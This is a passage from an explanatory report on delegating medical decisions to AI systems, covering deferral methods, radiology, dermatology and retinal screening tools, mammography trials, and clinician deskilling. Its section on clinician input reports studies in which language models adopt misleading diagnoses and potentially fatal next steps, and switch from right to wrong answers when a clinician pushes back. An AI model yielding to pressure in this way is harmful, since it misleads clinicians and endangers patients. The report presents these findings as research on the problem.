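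Mozannar and Sontag's method adds a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier, so a network that detects pneumonia can output "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" or "defer". Training rewards the network for the right label on every case, and also for "defer" on cases the expert got right. The network therefore learns which kinds of cases the expert handles well. It defers on a new case if "defer" scores at least as high as the highest-scoring label.

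Training an AI to answer and to defer at the same time can produce a better division of labor. In one constructed example, an expert is always right about the larger of two patient groups, and the AI is too simple to fit both. An AI trained alone does badly on both groups because it is fitted to all the patients, while one trained with the option to defer leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one. The method's developers also tested it on chest X-rays, but they used simulated experts, so those tests do not show how well it predicts real radiologists' errors.

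The data requirements are demanding. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis assumes recorded expert answers and a fixed mix of cases, and would need extending if the experts' behavior changed. A hospital that hires new radiologists or updates its AI can't assume that last year's division of cases between them still works.

Google DeepMind's CoDoC (2023) learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image and when to defer to a clinician. In a hypothetical scenario using a large set of British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25%.

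### Why the AI's confidence is not enough

The simplest rule lets the AI decide whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 95%. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this rule applies the same penalty for deferring to every case. But an AI that is 95% sure should decide a case itself if clinicians get such cases right 80% of the time, and defer if they get them right 99% of the time.

The confidence score may also leave out important facts about the patient. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, illustrate this with COBIx, an AI that assesses biopsies from the large bowel. COBIx uses only the tissue slide, while the doctor who took the biopsy saw the bowel through an endoscope.

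In a hypothetical version, an AI labels 90% of normal biopsies "normal" and makes the same mistake with 5% of abnormal ones. The table follows 1,000 biopsies of each kind:

| | Bowel looked normal | Bowel looked abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal biopsies | 50 | 700 |
| Abnormal biopsies the AI labels "normal" | 2.5 | 35 |
| Normal biopsies the AI labels "normal" | 855 | 270 |
| Chance that a "normal" label is wrong | 0.3% | 11% |

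The same label is about 40 times more likely to be wrong in the second group. A confidence score that is accurate on average across all these patients would be far too high for the people who most need a pathologist.

In the workflow Jia and colleagues propose, COBIx would report a biopsy alone only if the bowel had looked normal and COBIx classed the tissue as normal with high confidence. Biopsies from patients with a history of transplants would go to a pathologist, because these patients can develop a rare condition that COBIx has not learned to detect. Every biopsy that COBIx classed as abnormal would also go to a pathologist, regardless of its confidence, because a wrong answer there could do the most harm.

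### Two proposals for separate roles

In a proposal published in March 2025, Jia and colleagues assign each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician with the AI's advice. Besides confidence, the criteria include the type of task, the patient's history, how much harm an error could do, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and clinicians.

The proposal is sensible, but the COBIx example covers only half of the delegation rule. Jia and colleagues set aside pathologists' weaknesses because these vary and nobody has defined them well, so the criteria mostly identify cases where the AI is unreliable, not cases where a pathologist would do better. Criteria based on known weaknesses also can't protect patients from unknown ones. Jia and colleagues report no trial of the workflow, and two of them co-founded Histofy, a pathology AI company.

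They raise other problems themselves. Trainees learn from simple cases, and if the AI takes those, new pathologists may see too few normal biopsies to know what normal looks like. These pathologists could then overestimate how common disease is and overdiagnose it. Delegation relieves the treating clinician of blame for errors in cases the AI handled alone, but the blame could shift to clinicians who audit those cases for the manufacturer.

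Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar made a similar case in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar thinks radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an AI's predictions, which supports his view.

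Topol and Rajpurkar describe three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares the patient's background from the record and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, some cases go to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both. A hospital could switch between them, for example by letting the AI go first overnight and the radiologist go first when teaching.

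Only the third arrangement is delegation, since the other two keep a clinician on every case. But splitting the tasks between the clinician and the AI doesn't make them independent. If the AI's summary omits a past cancer, the radiologist may read the scan without knowing about it, and no disagreement will appear on the screen. Switching arrangements during the day could also leave staff unsure whether anyone has looked at a given scan. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs that measure accuracy, efficiency and patients' outcomes, which is reasonable because the editorial proposes a framework but doesn't test it.

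### Ten thousand chest X-rays

A hypothetical hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 2,000 show something that needs attention. One radiologist misses 10% of those findings, and two reading the same X-ray miss 4% between them. The AI reports the 4,000 easy X-rays as normal with no human reader. Each of these would take a radiologist one minute to read, while each of the other 6,000 takes three minutes.

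| Arrangement | Findings missed | Radiologist hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 80 | 733 |
| AI clears 4,000, including 1 in 1,000 of the abnormal X-rays; two radiologists read the rest | 82 | 600 |
| AI clears 4,000, including 1 in 100 of the abnormal X-rays; two radiologists read the rest | 99 | 600 |
| One radiologist reads everything | 200 | 367 |
| AI clears 4,000, including 1 in 1,000 of the abnormal X-rays; one radiologist reads the rest | 202 | 300 |

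The AI handles 40% of the X-rays but saves only 18% of the hours. Jia and colleagues warn against expecting the two shares to match, because the cases an AI can safely clear are usually the ones clinicians finish fastest.

Compared with full double reading, the more accurate AI saves about 69 hours for each additional missed finding, and the less accurate one saves about 7. Many hospitals would accept the first tradeoff, since radiologists could find more than one abnormality in 69 hours, but the second is much harder to defend.

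An audit may not show whether the hospital has the more accurate AI or the less accurate one. If reviewers check 300 of the cleared X-rays, they have an 86% chance of finding no errors with the more accurate AI and a 22% chance with the less accurate one. A more efficient test is to run the AI on a large set of X-rays already known to be abnormal and count how many it clears.

### Normal chest X-rays in practice

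ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, works much like the AI in this example, reporting only X-rays that it is highly certain are normal. Oxipit introduces it to a hospital in three steps:

1. ChestLink reads past X-rays, often a couple of years' worth, and staff examine its possible misses one by one. This takes from three weeks to three months and shows how many X-rays it could clear.
2. ChestLink runs in the background on new X-rays while radiologists report them as usual. Staff from Oxipit and the hospital investigate each mismatch.
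3. ChestLink reports normal X-rays alone, with periodic audits.

The second step is a silent trial, with no supervised stage after it. Skipping that stage is easier to justify for this task than for a chatbot that interviews patients. The radiologist writes a report anyway, without seeing the AI's answer, so anchoring cannot affect it. But comparing the AI's answer with the report still misses any abnormality that both the radiologist and the AI overlooked.

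ChestLink's manufacturer, Oxipit, says the share of X-rays it can report alone ranges from a few percent to 60%, depending on the hospital. When announcing a partnership with the platform company deepc, Oxipit said ChestLink could report up to 40% of X-rays alone, with sensitivity (the share of abnormal X-rays it flags) above 99.9%. Oxipit also gives a figure of up to 80%, but this refers only to routine healthy X-rays.

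Much of the variation comes from differences between patients. Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which performs about 110,000 chest exams a year, uses ChestLink for preventive checkups of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Most of these people are presumably healthy. A hospital that treats complex illness would have fewer X-rays to delegate. Some buyers also prefer to keep a radiologist involved. The German Medical Institute in Cyprus, for example, chose Oxipit software that drafts reports semiautonomously, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*.

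### Fewer readers for most mammograms

The best randomized evidence concerns a more limited kind of delegation, in which the AI decides how many radiologists read a scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Sweden's MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the AI as Transpara 1.7.0. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

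The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) focuses on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening round or within two years of her last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
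|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that 29% more cancers were detected, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Gommers and colleagues set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers with AI, and they did. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, despite the title of AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

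This is strong evidence that most mammograms don't need a second radiologist if the first one has the AI's help. It does not show that they can go without a radiologist, because a radiologist read every scan. The AI both sorted the mammograms and helped radiologists read them, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Newer software would probably detect more cancers, but its scores of 1 to 9 might cover a different group of women. A screening program would therefore need to check the cutoff again after an update.

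### Dropping the second read for skin lesions

In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), one AI already discharges patients from a cancer pathway. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyzes magnified photographs of skin lesions that family doctors have referred as possible cancer. If it labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what changes to watch for. A dermatologist reviews all other lesions. During an earlier, supervised stage, dermatologists also did a "second read" of the lesions that DERM labeled benign.

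The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, changed its advice on ending the second read within nine months. In August 2024, a draft of its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) called for more research before NHS use and warned that DERM acting alone might miss 1 in 20 melanomas. In March 2025, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital (2025) in London announced that DERM was identifying benign lesions there without a dermatologist's review. In May, NICE's final guidance (2025) allowed NHS use for three years while the company collects more evidence.

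NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". This is a loose condition for a cancer test because it sets no number of cases or error rate. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* explains that the second-read period lets staff get used to taking good photographs and applying the rules on which lesions DERM may assess, which would make it more a test of the clinic than of the AI.

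Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospitals in Greater Manchester, over three months from November 2024. Dermatologists reviewed 311 cases in which DERM had given a diagnosis and the patient was not going straight to a clinic. They discharged 231 patients and called in 80, of whom 35 had biopsies. This second read caught four cancers that DERM had labeled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

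Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. Review found four people with a cancer that DERM had missed, but it also called in 76 others who did not have one. A needless appointment does far less harm than an untreated squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, so the two errors should not be weighted equally, even though the dermatologists made DERM's decisions worse by that measure.

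NICE reports that about 6% of urgent NHS skin referrals are cancer, that DERM can't assess roughly a quarter of lesions, and that a second read might raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. By a rough calculation, dropping the second read would mean about 14 more missed cancers for every 10,000 referrals. Skin Analytics estimates that the same change would free about 900 dermatologist appointments, which is roughly 65 for each additional missed cancer. This calculation combines figures from different sources and ignores how dangerous each cancer is. NICE found no evidence that DERM alone is less sensitive than a dermatologist, though the studies were not designed to prove that the two are equally good.

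The company's own data are more favorable. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, examined 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. When DERM labeled a lesion benign, it was not cancer 99.5% of the time, but 22.5% of the lesions examined had no confirmed outcome. The Manchester figure is about 98.7%, but it is based on only four missed cancers, so the difference could be due to chance.

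Such percentages can also make a test seem better than it is. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital says DERM is 99.96% effective at ruling out melanoma. If 1 lesion in 100 were a melanoma, a test that called every lesion benign would be right 99% of the time. The share of melanomas DERM catches is more informative.

McLauchlan and colleagues had a dermatologist review every lesion because otherwise they would have known much less about the ones DERM called benign. A hospital that drops this second read will learn of a missed cancer only if the patient comes back, and the patient may go elsewhere or wait years. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that no discharged patient had returned with cancer in the same lesion, which is encouraging, but it could have missed cancers for the same reasons. A hospital could preserve much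 of the information at a fraction of the cost by continuing the second read for a random sample of benign results and checking cancer records for everyone else.

NHS England keeps the second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years, because DERM has assessed few cancers in these patients. The company says this affects 2% to 4% of patients. This is a good use of delegation because it limits the AI's authority where there is less evidence, without making everyone else wait for that evidence.

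### The eye test that skipped the supervised stage

The FDA cleared IDx-DR for autonomous use in 2018, although Jia and colleagues write that no device had such approval. IDx-DR, which its maker has since renamed LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test later. It never went through a period in which specialists approved its results.

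It did go through a demanding trial. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images, which three expert readers graded without seeing the AI's result. The team set the targets in advance, and the company could not change the algorithm during the study.

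IDx-DR detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against a target of 82.5%. It gave a result for 96% of patients. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, about 10 percentage points higher than in the trial, where nobody supervised the AI's decisions.

IDx-DR still missed 25 of the 198 people with disease whose results Abràmoff and colleagues could analyze. In its decision, which Innolitics reproduces, the FDA accepted this partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what the first one missed. The agency also noted that patients should keep seeing an eye specialist for other conditions, that a false alarm leads to an exam people with diabetes should have every year anyway, and that patients whose photographs the AI cannot read get another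 test or a referral.

The alternative to the AI mattered too. Fewer than half of people with diabetes had the recommended eye exams, so many of those IDx-DR tested might otherwise have had none. And the doctors in primary care clinics could not have supervised it well, because many are not comfortable judging a retina themselves. A supervised stage would have required the specialists whose scarcity was the reason for building the device. Expert readers could instead measure its accuracy once, in a trial, and leave the clinics to use it. (Adoption after clearance was a separate problem.)

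IDx-DR does not replace an eye exam, even though the FDA cleared it. It looks for one disease, and in the trial it did not flag 6 of 11 people with a sign that can indicate glaucoma. The FDA required warnings about this. Newer systems are more accurate. One from AEYE Health, which works with a handheld camera, detected 92% to 93% of cases in its trials, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*. The FDA's reasoning applies at least as well to these newer systems, because it depends mainly on the disease and on what happens after each result.

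That reasoning is harder to extend to other tasks, because a wrong "normal" has different consequences in each:

| System | What the AI decides alone | What could catch a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | No referral now; test again later | The next screening, or a routine eye exam |
| ChestLink | The X-ray is normal | The doctor who ordered it, if symptoms continue |
| DERM | The lesion is benign; the patient leaves the urgent pathway | The patient, by noticing a change and returning |
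| Transpara in MASAI | One radiologist is enough | The radiologist who reads the scan |

DERM has the weakest protection of the four, because a patient who has just received an all-clear may be slow to return, and a melanoma can spread in the meantime. The case for keeping some second reads is therefore stronger for DERM than for IDx-DR, even though DERM's reported sensitivity is higher.

An AI that manages a whole consultation would be even harder to clear in this way. IDx-DR answers one yes-or-no question, and expert readers with better images can establish the right answer within days. A consultation may have several acceptable treatment plans, and errors in a plan may appear only after the patient has followed it.

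## How expertise passes between clinicians and AI, and how it is lost

During a supervised stage, clinicians and the AI can learn from each other. Clinicians know things about their patients and clinics that the AI does not, and the AI may recognize patterns that a particular clinician never learned. If each picks up some of what the other knows, both should be better by the end of the stage. But they can also pick up each other's mistakes and bad habits, and clinicians who rely on the AI may lose skill.

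### Four routes from clinician to system

| Route | Knowledge it captures | What corrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| Input on a single case | What the clinician saw, heard or suspects | The clinician's mistakes, which the AI may repeat |
| Overrides used as training labels | Where clinicians tend to disagree with the AI | Habit, haste, and errors that nobody noticed |
| Adjusted thresholds and alerts | Which problems staff think are worth an interruption | Convenience, if staff silence a warning because acting on it is too much work |
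| Local rules in prompts or protocols | What guidelines require and what the clinic can provide | Rules that are outdated, incomplete or wrong |

A clinician's input on a case helps only that patient unless someone saves it. The input can be a fact, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug last week, or an opinion, such as that the patient probably has pneumonia. Facts are usually safer to share, because a wrong opinion can lead the AI to the same wrong answer.

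Clinicians' overrides can be unreliable training data because the clinician may be wrong. In the earlier example of an AI that got 900 of 1,000 cases right, the clinician overturned 85 answers and ended up with the right answer in only 28 of those cases. Retraining the AI on those 85 overrides would teach it 57 wrong answers. The clinician also accepted 60 of the AI's errors, which would enter the training data as confirmed answers.

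A clinician's approval can be poor evidence of their judgment even when the AI was right. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarizes a Lancet article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce human review to a cursory approval. Rejections are ambiguous too. Korom and colleagues point out that a clinician at Penda Health who left a red alert from AI Consult unresolved might have missed it, seen it without reading it, or disagreed with it. Only a clinician who disagreed made a medical judgment about the alert, and that judgment could still be mistaken.

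Overrides make better labels if clinicians give a reason for each one and a later test result or independent reviewer settles who was right. Reviewers also need to check some of the approvals, or the AI won't learn from errors clinicians missed.

Adjustments to an alert threshold can reflect workload rather than medical knowledge, as they did at Penda. In early testing, AI Consult raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered the requests reasonable, but meeting them all would have meant changing clinicians' documentation too much. Penda therefore made the threshold more lenient, while keeping red alerts for missing vital signs. The change was sensible given the workload, but it did not mean the missing history was harmless. A hospital with more time per patient might want the stricter setting back.

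Local rules are the easiest kind of knowledge to inspect. Penda wrote Kenyan guidelines and facts about the clinics and local diseases into GPT-4o's prompts, rather than retraining the model. Staff can read and correct these rules and keep them when they switch to a newer model, although they still need to test how the new model follows them.

However, written rules include only what their writers thought of. One clinician complained that AI Consult raised red alerts about injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything. Another wanted it updated with Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks.

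### When the AI repeats the clinician

*Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance* (Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet on 35 complex hospital cases from November 2023 to September 2024. Resident physicians first listed possible diagnoses without AI. When the models received the pooled lists of several residents, they included the right diagnosis more often and ranked it first more often. A single physician's list sometimes improved a model's answer and sometimes made it worse.

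Pooling doctors' lists of diagnoses probably helps because the others are less likely to all share one doctor's blind spot. Pooling also makes the input more likely to contain the right diagnosis, so the models may have been partly copying and reordering what they received. In most clinics, only one doctor would supply the list.

The residents' own lists also improved after they saw o1's. This shows that they could use the model's help on the same case, but not that they learned to do better alone on the next one.

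In March 2026, researchers reported what happens when the clinician's input is wrong. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 61 published case records and ran each case 20 times under three conditions:

- The model saw only the case.
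- It also saw an expert's possible diagnoses, including the right one, and sensible next steps.
- It saw a misleading version, which left out the right diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might take.

The prompt included instructions to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, the expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading list lowered it by 5.4. With the misleading list, GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while the share for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting did not fall.

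These averages, which seem to favor sharing the clinician's opinion, measure how good the AI's answer is, not what it adds to the clinician's. When the clinician's list already contained the right diagnosis, an AI that repeated it added little, except perhaps by moving it to the top. A second opinion matters most when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases most models did worse after seeing the clinician's list. As in Everett and colleagues' trial of GPT-4, the practical lesson is to get the AI's answer before sharing the clinician's.

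Lopez and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could persuade a model to change its diagnosis. The table's middle column covers cases where the model was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis. The last column covers cases where the model was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
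|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, without extended reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o accepted almost any correction, so its agreement was weak evidence that the clinician was right. Qwen3 with extended reasoning resisted bad arguments but also rejected most good ones, so a clinician could not easily have taught it anything about the case. GPT-5 also became more resistant to correction when it reasoned for longer. A hospital therefore needs to test how often a model changes its answer when challenged, both when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

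Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning.

Two simple measures reduced the damage. One was to add to the clinician's input a statement that they were not confident in their reasoning. In tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the right diagnoses lost to misleading input while keeping the benefit of expert input. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. It also depends on the clinician or the software adding the statement even when the clinician may feel sure.

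The other measure was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Across all the models, the share of potentially fatal steps repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and about 73% of the expert's helpful steps were kept. The improvement for a real user would be smaller, because the 32.1% counts every step that appeared at least once in 20 runs, and a clinician who asked only once would see fewer of them.

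All the models in both studies now have successors. Newer models may resist misleading input better, as some of the studied models already did, but this resistance is useful only if they also accept good corrections.

### Teaching clinicians to act on alerts

Knowledge also passes from the AI to clinicians. The Kenyan quality-improvement study by Korom and colleagues provides some of the best evidence of this and shows how much work it took. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult, running on GPT-4o, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

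A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of visit records without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main period, from March 1, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. These figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool.

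In the first month, the reductions were much smaller, at 6% for diagnostic errors and 4% for treatment errors, and neither was clearly different from zero. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one problem was still red at the end. This share began at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly more of the flagged problems than clinicians who could not.

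Some of the causes were technical. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the software had slowed down under heavy use and its advice was arriving too late. Engineers reduced the average response time to less than three seconds. In this early period, an infant with vomiting, a fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible.

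Clinicians' work habits also contributed. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, too late for a warning about the prescription to be of much use. Penda coached them to document during the visit and wait for the AI's response before moving on. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly feedback. Managers also showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers', which surprised many of them.

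The left-in-red rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed around 40% among those without it. The coaching did not work for everyone, since the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse again toward the end. The follow-up randomized trial also found that clinicians often made only some of the changes a good alert recommended.

Clinicians in the AI group also came to trigger fewer initial alerts. The share of their visits in which the AI's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. These first responses came before the clinician had seen any advice on that part of the visit, so Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as learning. The share also fell for history-taking alone, where earlier alerts in the same visit could not easily explain the drop.

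The fall probably happened both because clinicians learned better medicine and because they learned to write notes that GPT-4o was less likely to flag. Notes in the AI group grew from about 500 to 600 characters, though notes in the other group also grew. Fewer first alerts on treatment suggest that clinicians were choosing treatments differently, but the AI still assessed those choices from the written record. To find out whether the learning lasted, Penda would have had to remove the tool and have reviewers assess the clinicians' unaided work.

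The design has other limits:

- Only clinicians with AI Consult received the coaching and comparisons with their peers. The study therefore measures the tool and coaching together, and some of the gain might have come from coaching without any AI.
- The physicians rated written records, which AI Consult had prompted clinicians to improve. Two physicians rating the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.
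- Both groups worked in the same clinics. One clinician described a "ripple effect" on colleagues without AI, which would make the measured benefit too small.
- OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyze it.

Patient outcomes did not clearly differ. About 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group reported not feeling better, but the follow-up calls reached fewer than 40% of patients. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

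A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give clinicians better advice to learn from, but it would not fix late alerts or delayed notes.

### Polish endoscopists without their AI

Using AI can also make clinicians worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

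*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after.

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 points (1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The two lead researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centers and among most of the doctors. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the finding the first real-world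 clinical evidence of deskilling.

The study gives reason for concern, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline. It was retrospective and had no comparison group of centers without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The reason for the colonoscopy, which strongly affects how likely a doctor is to find something, was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination. These adenomas matter most for cancer, but they were too rare to rule out a sizable change.

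The speed of the decline is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Excluding a start-up period, the 19 doctors performed 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 each. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognize an adenoma that quickly. They may have started to search less actively because they were used to a screen that marked suspicious spots for them. A change in habit could harm patients as much as lost skill when the AI is off, but it should be easier to reverse.

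In a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe this as skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and attend to something else. A doctor who spends less effort spotting growths might take more care to examine the whole bowel lining with the camera. They argue that this reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

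Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that rigorous trials should come next. They also noted that if doctors in older trials of this kind of AI used it for some patients and not for others, their unaided work may have deteriorated, making the AI look more helpful than it was. A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. If unaided detection had fallen by 6 points in all those trials, which nobody has shown, the gain over doctors who had never used AI would be only about 2 points.

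### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting decline in the share of colonoscopies that detected at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The doctors worked first without AI, then with Medtronic's GI Genius, and then without it again.

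| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

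Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. Researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore be temporary.

The Norwegian result also does not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial did not count polyps under 5 millimeters, which are easier to miss, so it could have overlooked a decline in finding them. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial has little data on them.

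Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Over that time, ordinary improvement with practice could hide a loss caused by AI. The same problem affects the results for Norway's less experienced doctors, who averaged 17 months between the first phase and the last.

The Polish and Norwegian studies both used software that has probably been improved since. Doctors could rely more on better software, so newer versions would not necessarily reduce the risk. Both studies also tested visual search, so it is unclear whether their results apply to doctors who review a language model's diagnoses. Those doctors may lose skill faster, more slowly or not at all.

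The contrast with Kenya suggests that timing could matter. AI Consult commented and gave its reasons after clinicians had made a decision, so they could learn from the correction. Colonoscopy software may mark a polyp before the doctor has found it, which removes the need to look. No trial has directly compared the two arrangements. If timing does explain the difference, making clinicians answer first would protect their skill as well as expose the AI's errors.

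### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

When an experienced doctor loses a skill, a hospital can compare their unaided work with an earlier record, and practice may bring the skill back. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. The hospital has no earlier record to compare with, and the trainee and the hospital may not notice the gap until the AI fails.

An October 2026 meta-analysis by Altal, Jadallah and colleagues found that AI helps trainees and less experienced endoscopists find more adenomas, as its title states (*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*). Patients benefit from that immediately. But a trainee who finds more adenomas with AI may be learning to search well or learning to wait for the software, and the detection rate with AI does not distinguish between the two.

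In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. They argue that trainees who watch for the AI's marks may never develop the wide, systematic search that the best doctors use. They recommend regular sessions without AI and formal tests of unaided skill.

The colonoscopy trials have not tested this fear. The Polish doctors were all experts, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A proper test would randomize beginners to train with or without AI and then assess both groups without it. The same question applies to trainees who learn to diagnose with a chatbot available.

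### How long supervision can last

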